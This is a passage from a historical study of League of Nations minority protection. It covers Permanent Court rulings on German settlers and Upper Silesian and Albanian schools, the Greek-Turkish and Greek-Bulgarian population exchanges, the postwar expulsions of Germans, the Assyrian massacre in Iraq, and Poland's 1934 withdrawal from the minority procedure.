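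It achieved this, at least on paper, on November 5, 1937, when the two governments issued identical declarations on the treatment of minorities. The declarations covered only Germans in Poland and Poles in Germany. The Jews who were German citizens had no state to bargain for them. But more than 1,000 Jews in German Upper Silesia were Polish citizens, and the Polish consul secured better treatment for them until Germany expelled them in October 1938.

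## The Permanent Court on minority rights, 1923 to 1935

Calonder could only advise governments in Upper Silesia, and the League Council could normally act only if the accused state agreed. The Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague decided by majority vote and published its reasons. Its rulings dealt with two questions the minority treaties had left open: who decides whether a person belongs to a minority, and whether applying the same rule to everyone counts as treating a minority equally.

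### Two routes to the Court

A Council member could sue the bound state under the Polish treaty or the Geneva Convention on Upper Silesia. The Council could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion under Article 14 of the League Covenant. An opinion was not binding in itself, but the Council could hardly ignore one it had requested.

Minorities could use neither route and had no part in the proceedings, even when their own petition had led to the case. In the Albanian schools case, the Permanent Court of International Justice heard a Paris law professor for Albania and a diplomat for Greece, but the Greek-speakers of Albania had no lawyer of their own.

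### Settlers and citizens, 1923

Prussia set up a commission in 1886 to settle German farmers in its Polish provinces. When the war ended in November 1918, many of these settlers had signed contracts for their farms but had not completed the formal transfer of ownership. Poland took over the Prussian state's land, declared itself the owner of these farms and began to expel the settlers, including some who had become Polish citizens. According to the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Settlers of German origin in the territory ceded by Germany to Poland* (1923), the Council asked whether the dispute came under the minority treaty and, if so, whether Poland had met its obligations.

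The Polish law of July 1920 did not mention race, but the Court concluded that the people the law would remove were German, as Motta (2021) recounts in *The Permanent Court of Justice and the German Minority in Poland (1923–1934)*. The Court required "equality in fact as well as ostensible legal equality". It accepted that Prussia had settled these people there to Germanize the region, but held that Poland could not respond with a discriminatory policy of de-Germanization. The settlers had acquired a right to the land when they signed their contracts with Prussia, and Poland had merely taken Prussia's place as the other party.

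A League committee had advised Poland in January 1922 to suspend its measures against the settlers. By the time the Court ruled, in September 1923, some settlers had already lost their farms and could at best receive money. The Council proposed full compensation for their losses, and Germany and Poland negotiated an agreement, which the Council approved a year later.

Five days after the settlers' opinion, the Court gave an opinion on who had acquired Polish nationality. Poland argued that people born in its new territory became Polish only if their parents had lived there both at the birth and on January 10, 1920, when the minority treaty came into force. The Court held that residence at the time of the birth was enough. Poland's reading would have made many Germans foreigners, who had no claim to the rights of Polish nationals and whose property the state could seize more easily. Romania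 had evaded its promises to the Jews in a similar way. The Court refused to accept an interpretation that deprived the treaty of much of its value.

The two governments then negotiated a convention, signed in Vienna in August 1924, that largely adopted the Court's reading of the rules on parents' residence. Disputes over individuals continued. Motta reports that, as late as August 1929, Poland conceded citizenship in 112 cases and stopped seizing those people's property.

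### Who belongs to a minority?

The Geneva Convention prohibited officials from checking whether a person belonged to a minority, and a parent's statement about a child's language was final. In 1926, after a rush of applications to the German schools in Polish Upper Silesia, the Polish authorities summoned the parents and questioned them anyway. They struck 7,114 children off the registers, as the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Rights of Minorities in Upper Silesia (Minority Schools)* (1928) records. Some parents then refused to send their children to Polish schools, and courts fined a number of them.

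Poland had some reason for suspicion. Motta notes that many Polish families thought a German school would help their children get secure jobs with the region's German employers. Members of the Polish majority were trying to pass as members of the German minority. But Calonder found that the authorities had no right to hold the inquiry, and that most of the affected children should go to the German schools whatever their mother tongue. The provincial governor refused to comply fully, and the Deutscher Volksbund, the main German association, appealed to the League Council.

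In March 1927 the Council adopted a compromise that deliberately left the legal question open. The Council urged Poland to admit children whose parents had missed the inquiry or had named both German and Polish as the child's mother tongue. In doubtful cases a Swiss education expert named Maurer would test the child's German, and Calonder would exclude any child who did not know enough to benefit from the lessons. Parents who had named only Polish could also ask for a test.

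Germany accepted the tests as an exception but insisted that even a child who spoke only Polish had a legal right to attend. Its representative quoted a Polish note of 1921 about Danzig, where the Poles were the minority. In that note, Poland had argued that only a parent or guardian could state whether a child spoke Polish, and that the school authorities had no right to check.

When Poland wanted tests for another 735 children in the autumn of 1927, Germany sued, claiming that parents had an unrestricted right to choose the school. Poland replied that parents had to state a fact about the child's language. In April 1928 the Court, with four judges dissenting, agreed with Poland that parents could not simply choose a language. They had to state what they honestly believed to be true, with some discretion in unclear cases. But the Court agreed with Germany that the authorities could not verify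 or dispute the statement, and it also barred them from putting any pressure on the parents.

The ruling left Poland with a rule it could not enforce, so parents willing to lie could get around it. Letting officials decide who was German would have been more dangerous for the minority. A hostile government could have reduced the number of people it had promised to protect, and parents who feared for their jobs might have given the answer the officials wanted.

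The Court's opinion of July 31, 1930, on the Greco-Bulgarian communities also combined facts and feelings. Greece and Bulgaria had agreed to let members of their minorities emigrate to each other's territory, and they needed to know which groups counted as communities with property of their own. The Court defined a community as people in a given place who share a race, religion, language and traditions, and feel solidarity because of them. It treated the existence of such a community as a question of fact, so a state could not abolish one by refusing to recognize it in law.

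### The children who failed the test

The judgment of 1928 did not settle what would happen to children who had already failed Maurer's tests. In May 1928 parents applied to send 172 of them to the German schools, and Poland refused. Calonder upheld the refusal in February 1929. He admitted that the judgment, read strictly, required him to admit the children, but he thought it obvious that children who had just failed a German test could not have learned the language since. A year later he ruled in favor of 60 excluded children who had applied for the 1929–30 school year. Poland rejected his opinion, arguing that the test results were permanent, and the dispute went back to the Council.

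In *Access to German Minority Schools in Upper Silesia* (1931), the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected Poland's argument by eleven votes to one. The Council had introduced the tests only for particular school years, and they measured whether a child could follow lessons in literary German, not whether the child belonged to the German minority. Most children in the region spoke a local dialect at home, so a minority child might fail and then learn enough German a few years later. Using a 1927 result to contradict a parent's 1931 declaration would also revive the kind of check the Convention prohibited.

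Children who had passed could stay, and those who had failed could apply again. But a child who had failed at seven was ten or eleven when the Court ruled, and had spent most of the time since in a Polish school.

### Equality in law and equality in fact

The Court returned to equality in fact in its opinion on Danzig, *Treatment of Polish Nationals and Other Persons of Polish Origin or Speech* (1932). It held that a measure worded generally could still amount to discrimination if it was in fact directed against Poles. Albania's closure of all private schools in 1933 raised the harder question of whether a ban could be unlawful even if the government had not aimed it at the Greek-speaking minority.

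Albania's government argued that the "equal right" to schools in its declaration depended on the rights other Albanians had. Once they had lost their private schools, it said, the minority could not claim to keep its own without becoming privileged. Greece replied that the main promise was freedom of education, and that equality only added to it.

The Permanent Court of International Justice began with the purpose of the minority treaties, which was to put minorities on an equal footing with other citizens and to let them preserve their own character. The judges thought that neither aim could succeed without the other. The Court reasoned that equality in law prohibits different treatment, but equality in fact may require it. After Albania's ban on private schools, state schools would still suit the majority, but the minority would lose the only schools that met its needs. Another article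 of Albania's declaration already promised all Albanians equality before the law, so the clause on minorities had to guarantee something more.

On the Court's reading, the minority was entitled to the right to schools set out in the declaration or to the right that other Albanians had at the time, whichever was greater. On the dissenters' reading, it was entitled only to the right that other Albanians had. When Albania abolished that right, the minority still had the right set out in the declaration under the Court's reading, but had no right to schools under the dissenters'.

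The dissenters were the Court's president, Cecil Hurst of Britain, along with Count Rostworowski of Poland and Demetre Negulesco of Romania. National loyalty poorly explains the dissent as a whole. Poland and Romania were both bound by minority treaties, but Hurst and Negulesco had sat on the Court that rejected Poland's case in 1931, when only Rostworowski dissented.

In *Opinion individuelle*, Hurst, Rostworowski and Negulesco argued that a right which does not depend on anyone else's cannot accurately be called equal. They agreed that equality had to be real in practice, but took this to mean that officials must treat Greek-speakers and other Albanians alike. In their view, nothing in the declaration allowed judges to replace this with "an elusive search after a perfect equilibrium". A minority's interest in its schools and a state's interest in controlling education were both important,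 and the declaration gave judges no standard for weighing them against each other.

The dissenting judges' best evidence was historical. In 1921 Greece had proposed a clause that gave minorities a right to their own schools but omitted the word "equal", and had presented its proposals as additions to the standard treaty. The Council instead adopted the standard wording, which included "equal". Clemenceau's 1919 letter to Paderewski had also described the corresponding Polish article as a protection against discrimination, without mentioning an unconditional right to schools. The majority answered that Albania had not contested the Greek proposal and that the British delegate who drafted the Council's report had said the declaration met most of Greece's requests.

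The dissenters seem to have had the better account of the drafting, but their reading would have protected the minority only weakly. A government normally hesitates to abolish a right that its own supporters enjoy, but it has little reason to hesitate when the majority can move its children to state schools that teach in its own language. The Court's reading closed this loophole but gave judges more discretion than the governments that signed the treaties had probably expected. Albania later allowed a limited number of Greek-language schools to reopen.

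### What the Court could and could not change

The Court usually worked quickly, and most of the delay came before it received a case.

| Case | Start of the dispute | Months before it reached the Court | Months at the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| German settlers | Petition, November 1921 | 15 | 7 |
| Upper Silesian schools | Petition, September 1926 | 15 | 4 |
| Children who failed the tests | Petitions for 60 children, late 1929 | About 14 | 4 |
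| Albanian schools | Closure, 1933 | More than 12 | 3 |

During these months the state could continue to evict farmers or keep children out of school. The Court could order interim measures to protect the parties' rights until it ruled, but it was reluctant to do so. In a dispute over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, Germany asked for an interim payment of 30 million marks. The Court refused, although it had already found that Poland had taken the factory unlawfully.

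Germany had no more success in 1933, when it sued over Poland's land reform. Petitions had accused Poland of breaking up the small and medium-sized estates of Germans while sparing large Polish ones. Germany asked the Court to stop Poland from taking more land until it had ruled. The Court refused because the suit concerned land that Poland had already taken, whereas the order would have suspended the reform for the whole German minority. Germany then left the League and began to improve its relations with Poland. It dropped the suit, along with another over the taxes of the Prince of Pless, a German magnate in Silesia. The Court closed both cases on December 2, 1933, without deciding whether Poland had broken its promise to the landowners. In August 1934, Motta reports, Poland placed the prince's companies under state control.

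The Court still had some advantages over the Council. The judge from an accused state had one vote and no veto, as Rostworowski found in 1931. The Council's compromise on the language tests applied to one group of children and avoided the legal question, so the same dispute returned within months. The Court, however, could apply a principle from one case to another. It relied on equality in fact in the case of the German settlers in 1923, and again in 1935 in favour of Greek-speaking pupils. Its rulings also changed later negotiations. In the talks of 1924, Poland could no longer plausibly claim that the settlers had no rights.

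In the earlier model's terms, the Court made it more likely that the guarantor would recognize a breach. It gave no government a greater stake (*v*) in acting on one, and it depended on governments for its cases. All of these rulings concerned minorities with a kin state: Germans, Poles, Greeks and Bulgarians. Poland's Ukrainians, who far outnumbered its Germans, had no such state in the League, and the Court never ruled on their rights.

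## Moving people instead of protecting them, from Lausanne in 1923 to the expulsions of 1945

In most of its rulings, the Permanent Court assumed that minorities would stay where they were. Its Greco-Bulgarian opinion of 1930 was an exception because it arose from an agreement to help them leave. The League of Nations supervised two such agreements in the 1920s. Under the larger one, Greece and Turkey exchanged about 1.6 million people, most of whom had fled before the two governments signed it. During the Second World War, Allied leaders cited that exchange as a model for removing the Germans of Eastern Europe.

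Removal avoids the commitment problem, since people who have left no longer need to believe their old government's promises. But they still need someone to pay for the houses and fields they leave behind, and a government that offers to help people leave can easily start pressuring them to do so.

### Greece and Bulgaria, 1919

Greece had won part of Macedonia in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and Bulgaria still wanted it. In July 1919 Eleftherios Venizelos, the Greek prime minister, proposed that a commission supervise the emigration of Greeks from Bulgaria and of Bulgarians from Greece. *The Versailles System of Peace Treaties and the Minority Protection* (Grizo, 2010) explains that Greek politicians saw no prospect of reconciliation and wanted to secure their gains. The two states signed a convention on November 27, 1919, the same day Bulgaria signed its peace treaty.

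Any adult member of a minority could emigrate within two years of the commission's formation. Emigrants changed nationality and took their movable belongings with them, and the commission arranged payment for their land. The convention fitted badly with the minority treaties. Greece's 1920 treaty allowed refugees of Bulgarian origin to return, while the convention assumed that people who left would sell their property and stay away. Grizo also notes that the convention guaranteed the right to emigrate but did not protect people from being forced out.

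This omission mattered because many people did not want to choose a country on the basis of nationality. According to Theodora Dragostinova's *Navigating Nationality in the Emigration of Minorities between Bulgaria and Greece, 1919—1941*, their reluctance undermined the voluntary scheme, and people eventually left as refugees. The historian Raymond Detrez describes Greek officials harassing Bulgarians in Western Thrace until they fled, many for the second time. He estimates that about 35,000 Greeks left Bulgaria and 42,000 to 66,000 Bulgarians left Greece. *December 9, 1927*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, cites a historian's figure of nearly 90,000, which he links to the property agreement that the two finance ministers signed that day.

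Greece also used the prospect of emigration as an excuse to postpone protection. In September 1924 Greece and Bulgaria agreed to let League representatives live in Macedonia and investigate complaints, but Greece did not ratify the agreement. According to the Women's International League's *The Problem of Minorities in Europe* (1926), Greece told the Council that it would put its minority measures into force once everyone who wished to move to Bulgaria had left.

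### Who wanted compulsion?

Greece and the Ottoman Empire negotiated a voluntary exchange in 1914, after the Ottomans had driven out many of the Greeks on their coasts, but the First World War stopped the plan before either state ratified the agreement. In 1919 Greece landed an army at Smyrna, on the coast of Asia Minor. Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal defeated it in the late summer of 1922, and the Christian population fled.

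Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian explorer and League high commissioner for refugees, reached Constantinople in early October 1922. *Fridtjof Nansen and the Greek refugee problem* (Psomiades, 2009) reports that Nansen found at least 750,000 destitute refugees scattered across Greece, Thrace and the Aegean islands, most of them women, children and old people. Thousands died of dysentery, typhus and cholera. The American Red Cross fed more than 700,000 people in Greece between October 1922 and April 1923.

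At the peace conference in Lausanne, nobody would take responsibility for making the population exchange compulsory. Leontiades (1935), in *Der griechisch-türkische Bevölkerungsaustausch*, traces the argument through the published conference documents. İsmet Pasha, the chief Turkish delegate, said that the Greek government had proposed it. Venizelos, who led the Greek delegation, attributed it to Nansen. Nansen denied this and said the great powers had asked him to arrange an exchange. The British delegate, Sir Horace Rumbold, answered that the exchange was Nansen's idea, but that Turkey's representative in Constantinople had told Nansen it would have to be compulsory. On December 14, 1922, Venizelos offered to withdraw his consent if Turkey would consider a more humane solution.

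Leontiades, an Athens lawyer, concludes that Nansen suggested an exchange and Turkey insisted on compulsion. This is probably right, since nobody at the conference contradicted Rumbold, though every delegate had a reason to shift the blame. Greece also had a practical interest in compulsion, because it had to house around a million refugees whom Turkey would not take back, and the Muslims of Greece owned land and houses.

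### The convention of January 1923

Greece and Turkey signed the *Convention Concerning the Exchange of Greek and Turkish Populations* on January 30, 1923 (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1923). It required Turkish nationals of the Greek Orthodox religion to move to Greece, and Greek nationals of the Muslim religion to move to Turkey, starting on May 1. None of them could return without the permission of the government they had left. The convention also covered everyone who had fled since October 18, 1912, so it made the flight and expulsions of the previous ten years permanent.

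Religion alone determined who had to move. Orthodox Christians in central Anatolia who spoke Turkish had to go to Greece, and Muslims in Crete who spoke Greek had to go to Turkey. They could not declare which group they belonged to, whereas in Upper Silesia a parent's declaration about a child's language was final. Doğan writes in *Uluslararası Sürekli Adalet Divanı’nda Türkiye-Yunanistan Mübadele Davaları* that Greece's representatives wanted to send Turkey its Albanian and Bosnian Muslims as well as its Turks.

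The convention exempted the Greeks of Constantinople and the Muslims of Western Thrace. Turkey had wanted the Constantinople Greeks to leave too, but Greece objected that it could not absorb several hundred thousand more townspeople, and the other delegations backed Greece. Article 14 of the peace treaty, printed in Milestone Documents' *Treaty of Lausanne*, also exempted the islands of Imbros and Tenedos and promised their non-Muslim inhabitants a local administration and a locally recruited police force.

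About 1.2 million Christians and 350,000 to 400,000 Muslims came under the convention. Koç University's *The Compulsory Population Exchange of 1923* gives a higher total, around two million. Only about 190,000 of the Christians were still in Turkey, so Muslims made up about two-thirds of the people the convention itself uprooted. Its defenders could say that it only recognized what had already happened to the Christians of Asia Minor, but this was not true of the Muslims of Greece.

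Detrez gives figures for three regions that show the combined effect of the Balkan Wars, the First World War and the exchanges.

| Region | Group | 1912 | 1924 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek Macedonia | Greeks | 513,000 | 1,277,000 |
| | Muslims | 475,000 | 2,000 |
| | Bulgarians | 119,000 | 77,000 |
| Western Thrace | Greeks | 87,000 | 189,000 |
| | Muslims | 111,000 | 84,000 |
| | Bulgarians | 35,000 | 23,000 |
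| Eastern Thrace | Greeks | 235,000 | 0 |
| | Muslims | 223,000 | 370,000 |
| | Bulgarians | 50,000 | 1,000 |

### The Mixed Commission and the Court

A Mixed Commission supervised the move. It had four Greek members, four Turkish members and three whom the League Council chose from countries that had been neutral in the First World War. It decided by majority, so the neutral members could settle any question that divided the Greeks and Turks. On paper, it had far more power than Calonder in Upper Silesia.

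The first serious dispute concerned the exemption for Greeks "established" in Constantinople before October 30, 1918. Many had moved there from other parts of Turkey. Turkey argued that its own courts should decide who was established, under its own law on residence. In the autumn of 1924, the city authorities began expelling Greeks while the commission was still considering the question. Greece appealed to the League, and the Council asked the Permanent Court for an advisory opinion.

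Turkey's representative, Tevfik Rüştü, told the Permanent Court of International Justice that setting aside Turkish law would violate his country's sovereignty and give some citizens a privilege. The Court replied on February 21, 1925, that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a treaty. It held that "established" described a fact, lasting residence. A Greek was exempt if he lived within the city's boundaries, had arrived from anywhere before the cut-off date, and had intended by that date to stay for an extended period. Practicing a trade or signing a long work contract could show this intention. The Court left individual cases entirely to the Mixed Commission.

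Using Turkish law would have let Turkey decide how many people it had promised not to expel. The Court had rejected a similar argument from Poland in 1923. Turkey did not join the League until 1932, as Doğan points out, but the two governments made an agreement based on the opinion. In 1930 they went further and recognized the Greeks then living in the exempted area as established, regardless of when they had arrived.

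### What happened to the property

The convention promised emigrants compensation for the property they left behind. The commission was to value it in gold currency, as if there had been no confiscations or forced sales since 1912, and give each owner a statement of the sum due. Owners were in principle to receive property of the same kind and value in their new country. The two governments would then settle the difference between their totals.

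This would have meant valuing the abandoned property of more than a million people, much of which had burned or changed hands. Arhire (2025), in *Relațiile dintre Grecia și Turcia (1923-1930)*, describes years of disputes over how to apply the convention. In June 1930 the governments gave up on individual valuations. Each kept the property emigrants had left on its territory, and Greece agreed to pay a balance of £425,000. The refugees had no say in this, and any further compensation had to come from their new governments.

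Greece also had to pay for resettlement. In 1924 the League sponsored a loan that raised about £10 million, or roughly £8 for each Christian refugee, for a Refugee Settlement Commission. The commission drained marshes, built villages and distributed land, much of it left by Muslims. Turkey settled its smaller number of arrivals without such a loan.

### Did the exchange bring peace?

Nansen told the conference that the great powers wanted to "unmix" the populations of the Near East because they thought this would pacify the region. He also argued that the departing Muslims would leave land on which refugees could support themselves. Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, accepted a compulsory exchange but called it "a thoroughly bad and vicious solution" and predicted that the world would suffer for it for a hundred years.

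Relations between Greece and Turkey did improve. The two countries signed a treaty of friendship in 1930, and Venizelos later nominated Kemal for the Nobel Peace Prize. Detrez agrees that some exchanges helped relations between states by taking the ethnic element out of territorial disputes. But Greece and Turkey probably had stronger reasons to reconcile than the exchange. Greece had lost the war decisively and was in no position to fight another, Turkey was satisfied with its borders, and both were worried about Italy.

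Bulgaria also took in its refugees, but it had not given up its claims to lost land. Detrez found that its governments were slow to settle the refugees permanently, since this might have suggested that Bulgaria accepted the new borders. The governments also used refugee organizations to support their territorial demands. In 1941 Bulgaria joined Germany's side and occupied Western Thrace and eastern Macedonia. Moving people removed one cause of conflict but created a group with a grievance against the neighboring state.

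Some objections to the exchange would stand even if it had guaranteed peace. Leontiades argued that it reduced people to objects of negotiation, at a time when treaties that moved borders usually gave the inhabitants a vote or a choice of nationality. The refugees lost their homes because of their religion, whatever they had done in the war. Many could not speak the language of the country that was supposed to be their homeland.

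### The minorities who stayed

A supporter of the exchange could argue that it spared people a worse fate. The Greeks of Constantinople, about 100,000 of whom remained after the exchange, offer a partial test of that claim. The peace treaty gave Turkey's non-Muslims the usual minority rights under the League's guarantee and required Greece to grant matching rights to its Muslims.

In 1932 Turkey closed many occupations to foreigners, which drove thousands of Greek citizens out of Istanbul (formerly Constantinople). In 1942 it imposed a wealth tax that officials set far higher for non-Muslims, and it sent people who could not pay to labor camps. On September 6, 1955, during the dispute over Cyprus, news spread of a bomb at the Turkish consulate in Thessaloniki, next to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk's birthplace. Crowds in Istanbul wrecked more than 4,000 Greek-owned businesses, about 1,000 homes and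 more than 70 churches. Estimates of the dead range from 13 to 37. After a coup in 1960, a Turkish court convicted the former prime minister, Adnan Menderes, over his part in the riots.

In 1964, during another crisis over Cyprus, Turkey expelled about 12,000 Greek citizens from Istanbul, and perhaps 30,000 relatives with Turkish citizenship left with them. Only two or three thousand Greeks remain in the city. Turkey never gave Imbros the self-government it had promised, and the island's Greek population fell from several thousand to a few hundred.

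The Muslims of Western Thrace fared better. They still number around 100,000, somewhat more than in 1924, though many have emigrated. Until 1998 a Greek law let the government take citizenship from people who were not of Greek descent if it judged that they had left Greece permanently. About 60,000 people lost their citizenship this way, most of them Muslims from Thrace.

Greece and Turkey therefore each held a minority that mattered to the other, as Germany and Poland had in Upper Silesia, where the threat of retaliation restrained even a Nazi government. That threat failed to protect the Istanbul Greeks, probably because Turkey cared more about Cyprus than about anything Greece was likely to do in Thrace. There was also no one to take complaints, as Calonder had in Upper Silesia, and the League, which guaranteed the treaty's minority clauses, had dissolved in 1946.

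The treatment of the Greeks in Istanbul suggests that Greeks elsewhere in Turkey would have had a hard time if they had stayed, and this is the best evidence in favor of the exchange. But a large Muslim minority survived in Western Thrace, even though Greece had lost the war with Turkey. A similar number of Muslims might well have survived in Greek Macedonia, where the convention left almost none.

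### From Lausanne to Potsdam

Governments copied the Greek-Turkish exchange from the beginning of the Second World War. When Romania ceded Southern Dobruja to Bulgaria in 1940, about 104,000 Romanians and members of related groups moved from there to Romania, and about 62,000 Bulgarians moved to Bulgaria from Northern Dobruja, which Romania kept. In March 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt told the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that the Allies should move the Germans out of East Prussia the way the Greeks had been moved out of Turkey. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in December 1944 that the Greek-Turkish "disentanglement" had in many ways been a success and had produced friendly relations ever since. He promised a "clean sweep" of the Germans from the land Poland would receive.

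Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed at Potsdam on August 2, 1945, that the Germans remaining in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary would have to go to Germany, and that any transfers should be "orderly and humane". Millions had already fled from the Soviet army, and Polish and Czechoslovak forces had been driving others out since the spring. As at Lausanne, the diplomats were partly approving what had already happened. They asked Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary to suspend further expulsions while the occupying powers worked out how many people Germany could take.

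About 12 million Germans fled or were expelled between 1944 and 1950. Seven to eight million came from Poland and the German provinces it took over, about three million from Czechoslovakia and around 200,000 from Hungary. Estimates of the deaths range from about 500,000 to more than two million. The lowest are counts of recorded deaths. The highest come from subtracting the survivors from the prewar population, and are probably too high because this method treats everyone unaccounted for as dead.

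Lausanne was a weak precedent for the expulsions of 1945. Greece and Turkey had negotiated, promised to pay for property and given a commission with neutral members power over both governments. Germany had no government to negotiate for it in 1945, and the Potsdam agreement gave the expelled Germans no claim to compensation. The peace that followed is also poor evidence that expulsion prevents conflict, because the victors occupied and divided Germany and later brought its two halves into rival alliances.

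Poland also sent about 480,000 Ukrainians to the Soviet Union between 1944 and 1946, while more than a million Poles moved west from territory the Soviet Union had annexed. In 1947 Poland scattered about 140,000 of the remaining Ukrainians and their relatives across the former German provinces. The Germans had already murdered most of Poland's Jews. Poland had signed the first minority treaty, and about a third of its people had belonged to minorities before the war. Its population was now almost entirely Polish. Governments were also turning from minority guarantees to individual human rights.

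## The collapse of the system, 1933 to 1939, and Germany's use of minority claims

The League's minority guarantees had lost most of their force well before the expulsions of 1945. On October 14, 1933, Germany announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. The same day, the League Council set up a committee to find a new home for the Assyrians of Iraq, hundreds of whom the Iraqi army had killed in August. Poland stopped cooperating with the minority procedure in September 1934. By 1938 Germany was pressing claims for Germans abroad without going through the League, and it used those claims to break up Czechoslovakia.

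### The Assyrians of Iraq

The Assyrians were a small Christian people, most of them from the Hakkari mountains in southeastern Turkey. They sided with Russia in the First World War, lost their homes and reached British lines in 1918. The League Council left the mountains to Turkey in 1925, and Turkey refused to let the Assyrians return. They stayed in Iraq, which Britain governed under a League mandate. Many of the men served in a British-run force there, and Iraqi nationalists distrusted them for it.

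Britain wanted Iraq to become independent and join the League in 1932. The League required a minority declaration first, and Iraq signed one on May 30. Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, had told the League's Mandates Commission in 1931 that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy of trust.

The Assyrians asked for self-government in a single district. The Mandates Commission rejected self-government but traced their unrest to the failure to settle them in a "homogeneous group". On December 15, 1932, the Council merely noted Iraq's intention to settle them, as far as possible, in "homogeneous units". Their patriarch, Eshai Shimun, complained that this change of wording allowed the government to scatter his people. His petitions appear in the League of Nations' *Protection of Minorities in Iraq* (1933). The League's later pamphlet, *The Settlement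 of the Assyrians, a Work of Humanity and Appeasement* (1935), maintained that Iraq had no single area large enough for them, a claim the Mandates Commission's rapporteur had thought unproven.

In June 1933 the Iraqi government detained the Assyrian patriarch in Baghdad after he refused to give up his political authority. In July eight or nine hundred armed Assyrians crossed into French-ruled Syria. When they recrossed the border in early August, they fought Iraqi troops, and historians still disagree about who fired first. Officials disarmed the men who had taken refuge in the village of Simele, and on August 11 Iraqi soldiers killed them. British officials estimated about 600 deaths that month, while Assyrian estimates run into the thousands.

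The news reached Geneva quickly. The patriarch smuggled a petition through friends because the police were watching his house and seizing his mail. He apologized for not using the proper channels and asked for an international commission to investigate. Mexico, the Irish Free State and Norway had the matter put on the Council's agenda, so the case got further than most petitions did.

The Council did not investigate. Iraq's representative expressed regret, promised help for the victims and said that the problem could no longer be solved locally. He asked the League to find a home abroad for Assyrians who wanted to leave, and the Council agreed. The League's 1935 pamphlet states that it was "not a part of this story to assess the blame".

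A committee of six governments looked for a new home for the Assyrians. It considered Brazil, British Guiana and the bend of the Niger in French West Africa, but most of the Assyrians who left Iraq ended up along the Khabur River in Syria. In September 1937 the Council ended the committee's work inside Iraq. According to the League of Nations (1937), the Assyrians who remained would again be an "ordinary national minority" with duties of loyalty to Iraq. They again depended for protection on the declaration of 1932, which had failed them within fifteen months.

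Outside attention had some effect. In November 1933 Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, told the British Parliament that Iraq had sent more police to Assyrian areas and that British officers in Iraqi service were supervising relief and the rebuilding of villages (Hansard, 1933). But when a member asked who was responsible for leaving Iraq without protecting the Assyrians, Eden named the previous government. In July 1934 the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, said that Iraq was responsible for their security and relief (Hansard, 1934). Neither man mentioned Humphrys's assurance in his reply.

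EBSCO's reference article *Iraqi Army Slaughters Assyrian Christians* calls the result a "generous whitewash" that Britain obtained to protect its position in Iraq. This is plausible, since Britain had kept air bases there under a 1930 treaty and needed Iraqi goodwill to use them. In terms of the earlier model, Britain's cost of acting (*c*) was high, and no other Council member had much of a stake (*v*). The massacre contradicts the United Nations study's finding that no state persecuted its minorities.

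### The campaign for generalization

The smaller states continued to complain, as they had in 1919, that the obligations were unequal. Latvia asked the League's Assembly in 1922 to study minority protection for all members, and Lithuania proposed a general convention in 1925. The Assembly only expressed the hope, in 1922 and again in October 1933, that states without minority obligations would treat their minorities at least as well as the treaties required. Germany blocked a further resolution that would have applied this principle to every group of citizens who differed from the majority in race, language or religion, including German Jews.

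Poland took up the campaign in the early 1930s. In 1934 it asked the Assembly to call a conference within six months to draft a convention that would impose the same obligations on every member. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, Yugoslavia supported the plan on behalf of its allies Czechoslovakia and Romania. Turkey and Albania also supported it, as did Iraq, where the Simele massacre had taken place only a year earlier. Canada opposed it, and Sweden and Switzerland wanted more study.

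Opponents of a general convention argued that the treaties had grown out of the special circumstances of 1919. They said a convention would create an "artificial problem" in countries that had no minorities or had already settled their relations with them. This objection was fair for some countries but not for Italy, which had closed the German schools of South Tyrol, a region it took from Austria after the war. The opponents also found it odd that states which called the system defective wanted to extend it to every country.

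The Assembly could adopt the plan only unanimously, so the Polish delegate did not insist on a vote. Haiti's delegate had suggested a convention on the rights of all people, whether or not they belonged to a minority, but the Assembly took no action on that either.

A general convention would have ended the complaint about inequality, but it would not necessarily have protected minorities better. The same Council would presumably have enforced it, and more of its members would have had reason to be lenient with one another. Poland may not have expected its proposal to succeed. Its foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the Assembly that he was not optimistic, and in the same speech he announced what Poland would do until a general convention was adopted.

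### Beck's declaration of September 13, 1934

Beck argued that nobody could justify protecting some minorities and not others, and that the existing system had produced disappointing results. Poland also complained that hostile states used the procedure for propaganda and that governments with no minority obligations used it to put pressure on those that had them. Beck said Poland would refuse "all co-operation" with international bodies that supervised its treatment of minorities until the League adopted a general system. He added that Poland's own fundamental laws would continue to protect its minorities.

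This meant the minorities had to rely on a promise from the government the treaty was meant to restrain. Poland's obligations were unequal, but Poland was not offering to renegotiate the rest of its 1919 bargain.

The timing probably had much to do with the Soviet Union, which joined the League five days later. Its permanent seat on the Council would give it the right to raise the treatment of Poland's Ukrainians and Belarusians. Poland had become less worried about Germany because Germany had walked out of the League and had signed a nonaggression declaration with Poland in January.

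Britain, France and Italy answered on September 14. Simon reminded the Assembly that Poland had signed the minority treaty and accepted the Council's procedure for supervising it, and said that no country could release itself from such obligations unilaterally. *League Sensation*, a news report printed in New Zealand that week, records that Louis Barthou of France and Baron Pompeo Aloisi of Italy supported him. Both accepted that the treaties might change, but only by legal means. Beck replied that the debate had changed nothing.

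The law supported the three governments, since Article 12 of the Polish treaty allowed changes only with the consent of a majority of the Council. Polish spokesmen tried to narrow the dispute by telling the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that Beck had rejected only the procedure, not the treaty. Poland would keep attending the Council but would supply no information about minorities and would vote against any resolution contrary to its position. Its veto let Poland block the guarantee without formally denouncing the treaty.

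Britain, France or Italy could have avoided the veto by suing Poland at the Permanent Court of International Justice, but none did. France was allied with Poland and was trying to draw it into a security pact for Eastern Europe. Barthou spoke of Poland as a friend and said he could not believe its statement was a threat. Britain and Italy had little reason to start a lawsuit that France did not want. Germany had brought all three earlier suits over minorities in Poland, but it now preferred to deal with Warsaw directly.

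### From petitions to direct claims

From the 1920s, Weimar governments secretly subsidized the schools, newspapers, farms and banks of German minorities abroad, partly to persuade people to stay in the territories Germany had lost. At the League of Nations in Geneva, however, German ministers had to present their complaints as treaty breaches and ask other governments for a remedy. After Germany left the League, it could decide for itself what counted as a grievance and what would settle it.

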